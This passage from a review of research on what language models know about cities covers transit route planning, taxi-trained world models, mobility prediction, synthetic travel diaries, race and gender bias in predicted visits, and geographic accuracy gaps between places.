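Some of the mismatches are probably good routes, because most trips across a large city have several sensible options and the reference is only one of them. When Guo and colleagues put Amap's suggestions into the prompt, the six models still matched the reference on only 72 to 74 per cent of connected routes. About 74 per cent is therefore a fairer benchmark for Gemini's 40.2 per cent than 100. But good alternative routes don't explain most of the shortfall for the weaker models. Among GPT-5.4's connected routes that differed from the reference, 45 per cent began or ended too far from the requested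 place.

When Guo and colleagues removed the place names and left only the coordinates, the share of connected routes rose for all six models, from 64.9 to 80.3 per cent in DeepSeek's case, but most routes went to the wrong part of the city. For every model except Gemini, the share that ended near the right places fell to between 11 and 24 per cent, and exact matches fell below 1 per cent. Guo and colleagues think the models defaulted to stations that appear often in text. Such stations are easy to connect correctly, so a model can produce a valid route that is useless to the person who asked.

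Gemini kept 79.9 per cent of its connected routes near the right places and matched 17.7 per cent exactly. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from locating the stations correctly.

Size doesn't seem to be what limits the models. Guo and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion weights on nearly 13 million planning sessions from Amap. On a larger set of 10,000 requests, 97.0 per cent of its routes were connected, and 71.0 per cent of those matched the reference route exactly, even though the model had to list every intermediate station. A version with only 0.6 billion weights also beat all six general models. The comparison favours the trained models, because their training routes and the reference routes come from the same routing engine, so they could learn Amap's preferences as well as the network.

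Even after this training, there was an accuracy gap within the cities. For trips starting in the 5 per cent of map squares with the fewest requests, the 4-billion-weight model's exact matches fell from 71.0 to 38.2 per cent, though 89.8 per cent of its routes were still connected. The model had learned the general structure of the network in these areas, but often not the route that people there would take. General models probably have a similar gap, which may be worse in cities with a lot of informal transport.

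### A street map learned from taxi rides

A model that gives valid directions doesn't necessarily have a coherent map. The best-known evidence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on taxi trips in Manhattan, with no ordinary text. Each trip was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E", and the models had to predict the next turn. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

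The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal states more than 90 per cent of the time. One model, trained on the shortest route between each pair of points, found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then tried a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. A model with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations for both rides. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and another model, trained on random routes through the streets, scored 0.50.

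The street map implied by the random-walk model's rides had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors couldn't explain this, because adding such errors at the same rate to rides from the true map produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

The weakness became clear when the models had to take detours. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route model's rides were valid. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid rides to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The random-walk model was far more robust, with 51 per cent of its rides still valid when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

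*World Modeling in Transformers*, a later analysis of the same models, found that the random-walk model did contain an accurate map. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe could recover the correct next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases. The model had trouble tracking its position on that map. On long rides far from the destination, its internal signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then sometimes chose a turn that was legal at another intersection but not at the current one. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

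The original conclusion stands for the shortest-route model, from which the same probe recovered the next intersection in only 23.5 per cent of cases. This model was trained on about 3 million rides, compared with 91 million. But a model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes did even worse, at 12.2 per cent, so the kind of route must matter as well as the number. Shortest routes may teach a model little about side streets because they rarely use them.

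The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same kind of random rides but also trained the model to predict its own next internal state. The map drawn from the model's rides was more consistent with the real streets.

The taxi experiments don't test whether the same is true of general language models, which are also trained on timetables, lists of stops and descriptions of streets. It might be, because most writing about getting around a city describes sensible trips between well-known places, which is more like the shortest routes than the random walks. That could be one reason why a model gives the standard route to an airport correctly but not an alternative when a line is closed.

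### How people move in four US metropolitan areas

Streets and transit lines limit how people travel but don't determine it. In September 2026, *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* tested what models know about movement itself. Its reference values come from phone location data that nearly a million people had agreed to share. The researchers used 2021 data for 8,756 census block groups in the Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco areas, each with at least 20 phones.

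The researchers computed eight measures of how the residents of each block group moved around. For each measure, they divided the block groups in each metropolitan area into thirds, labelled low, neutral and high. A model had to choose the right label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The prompt named the metropolitan area, defined the measure and gave the boundaries between the three classes. It also listed the block group's income, age structure, racial and ethnic make-up, car ownership and similar characteristics, along with its density, street connections, transit access and mix of land uses. Each characteristic had a value, a percentile within the metropolitan area and a label from "very low" to "very high".

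The prompt did not name the neighbourhood, so the test shows whether a model can use a description of where people live to work out how they move around. Despite the paper's title, it can't show whether the model has learned anything about Little Havana in particular.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary statistical models on 80 per cent of the block groups, then scored both these and the language models on the other 20 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of the best language model and the best statistical model, averaged over the four areas.

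| Measure | Best language model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the area people cover | 51.0% | 67.1% |
| Greatest distance between two stops | 49.5% | 65.3% |
| Typical distance from the centre of activity | 48.4% | 67.0% |
| Average trip duration | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| Variation in length of stay within a day | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Total distance travelled | 40.0% | 55.3% |
| How evenly people divide time between places | 39.4% | 52.7% |
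| Variety of routes | 34.2% | 48.0% |
| All eight | 43.5% | 58.0% |

The language models were best at estimating how widely people range, and no better than chance at estimating how varied their routes are. Overall, they beat chance by 10 percentage points, about two fifths of the trained models' 25-point improvement. That isn't bad for models that saw no examples, but the comparison overstates how well both groups did, because the researchers picked the best model separately for each measure in each area. No single model therefore scored as high as 43.5 per cent overall. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the best language model in 20 of the 32 cases.

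The best language models were about equally accurate in the four areas, averaging from 42 per cent in San Francisco to 46 per cent in Atlanta. How far they trailed the trained models varied more, from about 11 percentage points in Los Angeles to 17 in Miami, so the Miami descriptions contained more information that the language models failed to use.

### The same assumptions in every city

The researchers also wanted to know what the language models were assuming about cause and effect. They tested this in three steps:

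1. For each metropolitan area and measure, fit a regression to the phone data. The sign of each coefficient shows whether a characteristic goes with more or less movement when the others stay the same.
2. For every block group, ask the language model whether each characteristic pushes the measure up (+1), down (−1) or neither (0).
3. Multiply each answer by the sign from the regression, and test whether the product rises as the characteristic goes from "very low" to "very high". If it rises, the model's assumption points the right way. If it falls, the assumption points the wrong way.

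They report the results mainly for Gemma 3 27B, on seven of the measures. With four areas, this gives 28 combinations for each characteristic.

As a given characteristic increased, Gemma's estimates of movement nearly always changed in the same direction, whatever the measure and the city. The estimates rose with income in all 25 combinations of measure and city that had a clear trend, and with a mix of land uses in all 27. They fell with the share of Black residents in all 25 clear cases and rose with the share of Asian residents in all 25. But the regression coefficient for the share of Asian residents was negative in 27 of the 28 combinations, so the direction of Gemma's estimates was wrong in at least 24 of the 25 clear cases. The estimates also rose with the share of Hispanic residents in 21 combinations, while the regression coefficient was negative in 25.

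Two features of the test may make these results look somewhat worse than they are. First, the prompt told the model to decide whether a characteristic generally raises or lowers the measure, and then to apply that rule to the block group. This encourages one fixed direction within a city, though it doesn't explain why the direction stayed the same for other measures and other cities. Second, the regression holds income and the other characteristics constant, while the model may have estimated the association without those controls. If areas with more Asian residents are also richer, and people in rich areas travel over a wider area, that association could be positive even though the coefficient is negative.

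Applying one assumption to every city can bias a model's estimates, because a rule that holds in one city can be wrong in another. Suppose that people in dense districts travel less in one city because shops are nearby, but travel more in another because most jobs have moved to the outskirts. A model that always assumes density increases travel will do well in the second city, but in the first it will overestimate travel in dense districts and underestimate it in sparse ones. Checking the model in the second city would not reveal this directional error.

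Models' estimates of transport and daily movement drift toward a typical relationship between places and behaviour. This is harder to see than the drift toward a typical place described in the previous section, because the estimates can still vary a great deal between neighbourhoods.

This matters even more when the characteristic is race. If a transport agency used Gemma's estimates where it had no phone data, districts with many Black residents would tend to get lower estimates of movement for that reason alone, and the agency might then plan less service for them. The agency could not tell from the estimates whether real movement in a particular city followed that pattern.

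### Invented travel diaries

A model can also play a city's residents one at a time. Governments learn about daily travel by asking a sample of people to keep a diary of everywhere they go on a given day, which is expensive, and many people don't reply. In *Urban Mobility Assessment Using LLMs*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2024) had models fill in these diaries instead, for imaginary people whose age, sex, race, occupation and household type were drawn from census data. They compared the diaries with the 2017 US household travel survey in the San Francisco, Los Angeles, Washington, Dallas and Minneapolis areas.

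Without extra training, the models invented people who visited too many places and travelled for too long. In the San Francisco area, survey respondents visited an average of 5.35 places and travelled for 1.74 hours a day. GPT-4's invented people visited 6.96 places and travelled for 2.52 hours, and Gemini Pro's were similar. Llama 2's visited 5.55 places, close to the survey average, but travelled for 7.17 hours.

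Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 real diaries from across the country. The people in the diaries it generated now visited an average of 4.97 places and travelled for 1.53 hours. The sequences of places they visited, such as home, work, home, also became more realistic. The frequencies of these sequences overlapped with those in the survey by 43 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the original Llama 2 and 1 per cent for GPT-4.

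To find out whether the model needed local data, the researchers fine-tuned another version without any diaries from the five areas. This version did almost as well in San Francisco, with an overlap of 41 per cent. They take this as a sign that the method would work in places with no survey. But their comparison of the real surveys suggests that the five areas hardly differ, which could also explain the result. Real diaries from Los Angeles matched those from San Francisco about as well as the fine-tuned model's diaries did. A model could therefore score well by reproducing an average American day, without any information specific to San Francisco.

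The average hours of travel in the five areas point the same way.

| Metropolitan area | Survey | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1.75 | 2.58 | 1.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.74 | 2.52 | 1.53 |
| Los Angeles | 1.63 | 2.53 | 1.69 |
| Minneapolis | 1.61 | 2.54 | 1.44 |
| Dallas | 1.52 | 2.53 | 1.56 |

GPT-4 gave almost the same figure for all five areas. Fine-tuning brought the overall level much closer to the survey's, but the order of the areas was still nearly unrelated to the true one. The fine-tuned model ranked Los Angeles first and San Francisco fourth, while the survey ranks them third and second. The survey averages span only 14 minutes, so chance could easily have changed the order, and five areas are too few to prove much. But a planner would learn little from the model's diaries about how one city differs from another. The diaries would be a riskier substitute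 for a survey in a country where daily life is less like the American average, and this experiment includes no such place.

### Race and gender in predicted visits

The invented diaries began with a person's age, sex and race, so their quality depends partly on what models associate with those traits. Wu and Wang (2024), in *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model a first name, sometimes with a race and gender, and asked which of four places the person was most likely to visit. In one version, two places were career-related, such as an employment centre or an industry conference centre, and two served everyday needs, such as a grocery store.

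The table compares how often GPT-4o chose a career-related place with the share of real trips that were for work, according to the 2022 US household travel survey.

| Group | GPT-4o, men | GPT-4o, women | Survey, men | Survey, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.2% | 2.0% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Black | 33.5% | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | 14.5% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Asian | 28.8% | 14.1% | 11.9% | 11.5% |

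In survey data, work accounts for 1.4 times as large a share of trips for White men as for White women, but GPT-4o sent White men to career-related places 6.1 times as often as White women. It also exaggerated the difference between men and women in the other three racial groups. It produced large differences between races too, although the survey shows little difference, with work accounting for between 11.9 and 13.6 per cent of men's trips in every group.

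The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The survey's work trips are only a rough reference value, because an employment centre isn't a workplace and someone who goes there may be out of work. The format also magnifies small differences, because the model had to name the single most likely place. If it gave a career-related place a probability of 55 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women, and always named the likelier kind of place, it would name a career-related place every time for men and never for women. A study that asked for probabilities could find a much smaller gap.

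The differences were larger still when GPT-4o chose between places that Wu and Wang associate with wealth, such as a resort or an art gallery, and places they associate with poverty, such as a soup kitchen, a thrift store or a public transportation hub. It chose a wealth-related place for 95 per cent of White men, 93 per cent of Asian men, 49 per cent of Hispanic men and 33 per cent of Black men. When the prompt gave only a first name, it chose one 97 per cent of the time. Wu and Wang had no survey data on these visits, so they can't show that the model exaggerated a real difference. But people plainly don't go to resorts and art galleries instead of bus stations and thrift stores 97 per cent of the time. The model seems to have assumed affluence by default, except when the prompt said that the person was Black or Hispanic.

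Gemini and Claude often refused to answer. When the prompt described a Black person and offered places associated with wealth and poverty, Gemini refused 87.5 per cent of the time and Claude 37.5 per cent. Wu and Wang excluded the refusals and found similar differences in the remaining answers. In a synthetic travel survey, refusals like these would leave out Black residents most often.

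## Which cities are known better, and why

Amap's trained model planned worse routes in parts of a city where few people had asked for directions. Researchers have found similar accuracy gaps between whole cities and between countries. The usual explanation, which is probably partly right, is that models learn more about the places people write more about. A gap can also arise because a quantity is harder to estimate in some places, or because of how researchers score the answers.

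### Large and small American cities

Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, asked five models from 2023 about the 384 metropolitan areas in the United States. The largest is New York. The smallest is Eagle Pass in Texas, with less than a three-hundredth as many people. For each area, they asked for:

- the average salaries of nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers, which they checked against confidential figures from the job site Indeed, where Campanella works
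- the number of people that each of the area's ten largest employers has there, which they checked against figures from the company People Data Labs
- the driving time between random points within 20 kilometres of the centre, which they checked against Google Maps.

Each error is a percentage of the reference value. The table gives the average errors of three of the models for the ten largest and the ten smallest areas.

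| Quantity | Model | Ten largest | Ten smallest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Mistral 7B | 23.4% | 25.2% | 1.1 |
| Salary | GPT-3.5 | 15.0% | 23.3% | 1.6 |
| Salary | GPT-4 | 13.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 |
| Employees | Mistral 7B | 240.7% | 330.7% | 1.4 |
| Employees | GPT-3.5 | 100.1% | 323.0% | 3.2 |
| Employees | GPT-4 | 68.6% | 244.2% | 3.6 |
| Driving time | Mistral 7B | 215.0% | 431.7% | 2.0 |
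| Driving time | GPT-3.5 | 83.4% | 188.5% | 2.3 |
| Driving time | GPT-4 | 56.5% | 232.8% | 4.1 |

Across all 384 areas, errors tended to fall as population rose, but population explains only a small part of the differences. The strongest correlation between error and the logarithm of population was −0.41, for GPT-4's salary estimates, which means population accounts for about 17 per cent (0.41 squared) of the variation in those errors. The weakest was −0.008, for GPT-3.5's driving times. Campanella and van der Goot mark this correlation as highly significant, which can't be right for a value so close to zero with only 384 areas.

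The employer figures probably overstate how much better the models know large cities. An estimate that is too low can be off by at most 100 per cent, but one that is too high can be off by any amount. Suppose a model has no information about either place and answers 2,000 for every employer. If the true figure is 10,000 in a large city and 500 in a small one, the error is 80 per cent for the large city and 300 per cent for the small one. Large areas have much larger employers, so a model whose estimates lean toward the size of a typical employer would produce a gap like the one in the table even if it knew both cities equally well.

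Salaries are a better test because they vary much less between cities. GPT-4's salary errors were still 77 per cent larger in the smallest areas than in the largest. Some of that difference may come from the reference values, which are less reliable if Indeed has only a few salaries to average in a place like Eagle Pass. The study also measures only the size of the errors, so it can't show whether the models overestimate or underestimate salaries in small cities.

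### Town and country

More text about a place doesn't always make questions about it easier for a model. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. On questions from the news, the models did better for urban areas, and their answers about rural areas had less depth. On questions from social media, they did worse for urban areas, where they had trouble with slang and more complicated conversations. Gao and Thebault-Spieker call the rural problem a "poverty of data" and the urban one a "poverty of precision".

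The social media result may partly reflect what people in each kind of place talk about. Questions from a big-city forum might be about a single bar or bus stop, while questions from a rural forum might be about the county's only hospital. The questions would then differ in difficulty as well as location.

Some local statistics are obscure for urban and rural places alike. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on 34 statistics about 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural US counties, including the number of public libraries and the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilise. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2 per cent of the reference value. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.8 per cent right. Even if all its correct answers had been about urban counties, it would have got less than 40 per cent of the answers about those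 counties right.

### Gaps between countries

The larger studies compare countries, not cities. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, in about 200 countries. They measured errors as

error = | estimate − reference value | / the larger of the two

This runs from 0 to 1, so estimates of half and double the true figure count as equally wrong, unlike with the percentage errors in the table above.

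The average error was 0.32 in both North America and the region of Europe and Central Asia, and 0.46 in sub-Saharan Africa. It was higher in each lower income group, rising from 0.35 in high-income countries to 0.48 in low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income, with errors nearly three times as large. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions.

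Other tests of countries and regions found similar differences. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested was better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 parts of the world, and they did better on events in places with higher economic output, higher human development and more years of schooling.

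*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 against a Gallup survey of 125 countries. The survey asked people how many of their compatriots would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and the models estimated the average answer in each country. The models' errors were smaller in countries where more people use the internet and where income per head is higher. Depending on the model, internet use accounted for 8 to 24 per cent of the variation in error between countries, and income per head for 11 to 27 per cent.

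The newest of these tests, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026), put 9,045 questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each answer is a list of three to ten items from a Wikipedia table, mostly about sport, entertainment, politics or films. One question asks which sports venues with more than 15,000 seats opened in California between 2017 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five. The score combines how much of the correct list a model gives with how much of its own list is correct. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100.

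Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found a consistent order of continents, with the highest scores for South and North America and the lowest for Africa and Asia. However, 78 per cent of the questions are about the United States, which leaves about 2,000 for more than 60 other countries. The scores for some continents may therefore depend on a few hundred questions or fewer.

None of these results for countries applies directly to cities, because a model could know more about Nairobi, a capital with millions of residents, than about a small town in a rich country.

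### The documentation footprint

All of these studies have been read as evidence that models learn more about places with a larger documentation footprint, meaning more text and data in the public sources that developers may train on. The footprint does vary between places. In *Rural communities could be left behind by AI* (Insight on Business), Thebault-Spieker says that 1 per cent of people produce 60 per cent of the content on sites such as Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, and that they mostly live in cities. According to *JTS Wisconsin Rural Economic Summit Talk* (University of Wisconsin–Madison Extension, 2024), rural areas receive disproportionately few contributions, and the most prolific contributors often concentrate on "attractive" rural places instead of average ones. A county with a famous lake may therefore have a much larger footprint than a neighbouring county with the same population.

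The amount of text about a city online is not always proportional to its population. Campanella and van der Goot report that a Wikipedia search gives 114,067 results for New York and 1,516 for Eagle Pass, while a Google search gives 1.7 billion and 8.2 million. New York therefore has about 75 times as many Wikipedia results and about 207 times as many Google results, but more than 300 times as many people. Eagle Pass has more results per resident, but this doesn't help a model learn what nurses earn there, because that depends on how often the figure appears in the text it learns from, not on the city's population.

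The best support for the explanation comes from research that measures text more directly. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall improves with model size and with how often the topic appears. This fits Godey and colleagues' finding that probed coordinates were more accurate for countries that the training text mentioned more often.

The way a model splits up a city's name is another clue to how often the name appeared in its training text. Before training, developers run a program over a sample of text to choose the fragments that the model will read and write. A city name that is common in the sample often becomes a single fragment, while a rare one is usually split into several. Decoupes and colleagues used this as an indirect measure of how well the training text of ten models covered different parts of the world. Together with their other tests, it suggested that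 Western countries were over-represented. The measure reflects the training text more directly than a search count does, but it also favours short names and names that resemble common words.

### Six cities and the case of Shanghai

In *CityBench*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to relate individual cities' footprints to models' accuracy. They showed models street-level photographs from 13 cities and asked where each was taken. The best model, GPT-4o, named the right city 86 per cent of the time. Most models did well in major international cities and poorly in some less famous ones.

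Feng and colleagues chose three cities where the models had done well (New York, London and Paris) and three where they had done badly (Shanghai, Cape Town and Nairobi). They counted the Google and Wikipedia entries for each city as a stand-in for the amount of training text, and found considerably fewer for the second group. They describe this as initial evidence and expect that other factors contribute too.

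That caution is justified. If accuracy were unrelated to the counts, the three strong cities would have the three highest counts one time in 20 by chance. Feng and colleagues also picked cities from the two ends of the range and left out seven others that could have shown whether accuracy rises steadily with the count. Many other measures, such as the number of foreign tourists, might separate the two groups just as well. Recognising a street from a photograph also probably depends more on a model's training images than on its training text.

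Counts of search results and Wikipedia entries are a poor proxy for how much people have written about Shanghai. Google closed its mainland Chinese search service in 2010, and the Chinese authorities block Wikipedia. People in Shanghai write mostly in Chinese and on other sites and apps, many of which Google covers badly. The counts therefore miss much of this text, which some developers, especially Chinese ones, may have used to train their models. The counts are probably more accurate for Cape Town and Nairobi, where people write a lot in English and use Google.

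If Shanghai's real footprint is as large as that of Paris, something else must explain its poor result, possibly the photographs. Feng and colleagues took them from Google Maps and its Chinese competitor Baidu Maps. Google has very little street-level coverage of mainland China, so the Shanghai images presumably came from Baidu and may look different from those the models were trained on.

The counts could still be a reasonable proxy for a model trained mostly on English. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained on different amounts of Chinese text. If those trained on more did better on Shanghai but not on Nairobi, that would be good evidence for the footprint explanation.

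### Language and official data

Gaps between countries could instead come from the language of the question. A model can answer a question about a Saudi artist correctly in Arabic and get it wrong in English, so it may have learned a fact from text and still fail to give it to the person asking. The language of the question seems to matter less if it is widely used. *TiEBe* found fairly equal performance in most of the languages it tested, but a sharp drop in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

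Language can't explain all the differences between cities. Nairobi and Cape Town were among the weak cities in Feng and colleagues' comparison, although much of the writing about them is in English, while Paris was among the strong ones. The gap between large and small American cities is even harder to attribute to language, because nearly all the text about both is in English. They also share the same census and statistical agencies. Studies within one country therefore give cleaner evidence about the footprint than comparisons between countries.

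Missing official data can't be the main reason for the gaps that Moayeri and colleagues found, because they asked only for statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country. The models had probably been trained on some of these figures, since their answers sometimes cited the World Bank as the source. But the average error in 650 answers that mentioned it was 0.465, so a mention was no sign of accuracy. When a Cohere model could search the internet, its gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The figures for poor countries were evidently online, but the model had failed to recall them without search.

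The amount of text written about a place could still affect how well models know it. The World Bank publishes one unemployment rate for France and one for Chad, but newspapers, companies and students repeat the French figure far more often. Moayeri and colleagues also suspect that training data plays a large role, though they leave the cause to future research.

Outdated data can also widen the gap, because old figures are less accurate where things change quickly. Thirteen of the 20 models gave answers closest to the World Bank's values for 2021, although newer values existed. If a city grows by 5 per cent a year, a five-year-old population figure is about 22 per cent too low. If it grows by 0.5 per cent a year, the figure is only about 2.5 per cent too low. A model that had memorised equally old figures for every city would therefore be less accurate for the fast-growing cities of Africa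 and Asia than for cities in Europe.

The reference values can be uncertain too. Moayeri and colleagues note that the World Bank and the United Nations sometimes publish different figures for the same quantity. These differences may be larger for countries without a recent census. A model that correctly reproduces one organisation's figure may score worse because the test uses the other's.

### Quantities that are harder to predict in some places

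Some facts about rich countries are easy to estimate, even for a model that knows nothing about the particular country. Almost everyone in a high-income country has electricity, so an estimate of 100 per cent is nearly always right. The share of people with electricity varies widely among low-income countries, so a good estimate for one of them requires information about that country.

Measuring relative error can also widen the gap between places, because the same absolute error counts for more when the true figure is small. Carbon dioxide emissions per person were one of the statistics behind much of the gap in *WorldBench*. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes per person and a model answers 0.3, the error by Moayeri and colleagues' formula is 0.67. If a rich country emits 8 tonnes and the model answers 8.2, the error is 0.02, although both estimates are off by 0.2 tonnes.

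The climate survey may also have been harder to predict in poor countries. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute the larger errors there to the under-representation of those countries in training data. But in one experiment, they gave the models detailed data about a country under another country's name, and the wrong name changed the average error by less than one percentage point. With that much data in the prompt, the estimates seem to have depended on the data and hardly at all on what the models had learned about the country in training. Errors could then be larger in poor countries because opinion there follows the general pattern less closely.

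A fairer comparison would measure how much a model improves on a simple baseline in each group of places:

skill = 1 − model's error / baseline's error

Suppose that guessing the group's average misses by 10 points in rich cities and by 20 in poor ones, while the model misses by 6 and 12. The model removes 40% of the error in both groups, a skill of 0.4. It is equally informative about both, and its error is twice as large in the poor cities because they vary more. People who use the estimates still get less accurate numbers for the poor cities, and adding more text about those cities might not close the gap.

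### More than a gradient from rich to poor

A model's accuracy in a place is only partly related to how rich the place is. In *WorldBench*, the correlation between a country's error and its total economic output was only −0.19, and for population it was −0.14. The correlation with output per worker was stronger, at −0.40, but that still accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation.

The high scores for South America in *ListQA* also don't fit a simple gradient, because most South American countries are much poorer than those of Western Europe. One possible reason is that the question writers looked for popular subjects with Wikipedia tables, and South America's football and music are famous. The order of regions also depends on what researchers ask for. When Godey and colleagues probed older models for coordinates, South America was among the regions with the largest errors.

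*Paper2Data* (2026) used language models to find 65,632 urban datasets in the scientific literature. They were scarcest in upper-middle-income countries, not in the poorest ones. The paper suggests that upper-middle-income countries attract fewer foreign-funded data projects than poorer countries do, and still have weaker statistical systems than rich countries.

If models learned mainly from such datasets, their errors should be largest in the upper-middle-income group, but in *WorldBench* the errors on national statistics rose steadily as income fell. Two of the three weak cities in *CityBench*, Shanghai and Cape Town, were in countries that the World Bank classed as upper-middle-income in 2024. Brazil and Colombia were in the same group, yet South America did very well in *ListQA*. A count of research datasets seems no better than a count of search results as a general guide to what models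 know, though it may be more useful for the specialised urban measurements that few people outside research write about.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models make smaller errors on many questions, but their errors don't necessarily become more even across places. In the table from Campanella and van der Goot, the ratio of errors in the smallest areas to errors in the largest rises from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and again to GPT-4 for all three quantities. For salaries, the gap in percentage points also widens, from 1.8 to 8.3 to 10.2. GPT-4 estimated salaries better than GPT-3.5 in the largest areas but not in the smallest.

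Larger models don't always have a wider gap in accuracy between large and small areas. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had salary errors of 17.4 per cent in the largest areas and 27.2 per cent in the smallest. The 70-billion-parameter version had errors of 14.2 and 20.1 per cent, so the gap was smaller in both absolute and relative terms. Each group contained only ten areas, so one or two unusual cities could account for some of these differences.

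The country results give little evidence that the best models of 2023 were more even across regions than models overall. The most accurate model in *WorldBench* had an average error of 0.19, and every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. The most accurate model's error in its best region was at most 0.19, so its error in its worst region must have been at least about 1.5 times as large. That is close to the ratio between sub-Saharan Africa and North America for all 20 models together.

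Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 show that gaps remain, but not whether they have narrowed. *ListQA* still finds a consistent order of continents, and *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) finds that errors about restaurants vary between neighbourhoods of the same city, with models as recent as GPT-6 Luna. These studies use different questions and scoring from those of 2024, so a change in the gap could come from the test instead of the model.

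Asking current models the questions from *Big City Bias* would give a clearer answer. Campanella and van der Goot have published the employer figures and driving times, but newer models may have been trained on them. New driving times from Google Maps would avoid this problem. The relative gap might also begin to narrow without any specific effort to close it. Salary figures for New York differ somewhat between sources, which limits how far errors there can fall, while a model that is still off by 23 per cent in the smallest areas has much more room to improve.

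## Judgements of places that follow wealth

Most models will rate how moral or attractive the people of Eagle Pass are if the question takes the right form, although there is no correct figure to compare the rating with, as there is for a nurse's salary there. These ratings tend to be higher for richer places, which makes them the clearest examples of wealth-linked judgement.

### One prompt for temperature and morality

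The best-known evidence comes from Manvi and colleagues, who used the rating method described earlier. They asked five models from 2023 to rate 2,000 locations spread over the populated world from 0.0 to 9.9, changing only the topic at the end of the prompt. The models ranked places well on the six topics that had measured values, with a rank correlation as high as 0.89 for average temperature.

Manvi and colleagues then asked for ratings of residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They argue that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse to answer. To see whether the ratings followed living standards, they compared them with infant survival rates. The table gives the rank correlations.

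| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Attractiveness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Morality | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Work ethic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

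The last column weights each possible rating by the probability the model gave it. GPT-4 Turbo's plain answers about morality look nearly unbiased because it gave almost every place the same rating. But it still gave slightly more probability to higher ratings in richer places, so weighting raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.55. The highest correlation for any model was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's weighted ratings of intelligence.

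The lowest-rated places were mostly in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. When Manvi and colleagues asked about things that hardly depend on location, such as residents' body temperature, the models' ratings showed little agreement, so the prompt doesn't produce this pattern on every topic. Infant survival predicted the ratings of residents better than population density, built-up land or night-time light did, so the models weren't just favouring cities.

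Much of the pattern seems to come from the name of the country or state. Removing the address from GPT-3.5's prompt lowered the correlation for attractiveness from 0.50 to 0.34, and restoring only the state and country raised it to 0.49. Manvi and colleagues also mapped GPT-3.5's intelligence ratings within the San Francisco Bay Area. The ratings were low around Oakland and high around wealthy Palo Alto. They give no correlation for this map, so their evidence about neighbourhoods is much weaker than their evidence about countries.

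### Measuring the size of the bias

A rank correlation doesn't distinguish a model whose ratings run from 4.9 to 5.1 from one whose ratings run from 2 to 8. Manvi and colleagues therefore combine it with two other quantities in a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a rating and the model's mean rating. The answer rate, *a*, is the share of questions that the model answers with a rating.

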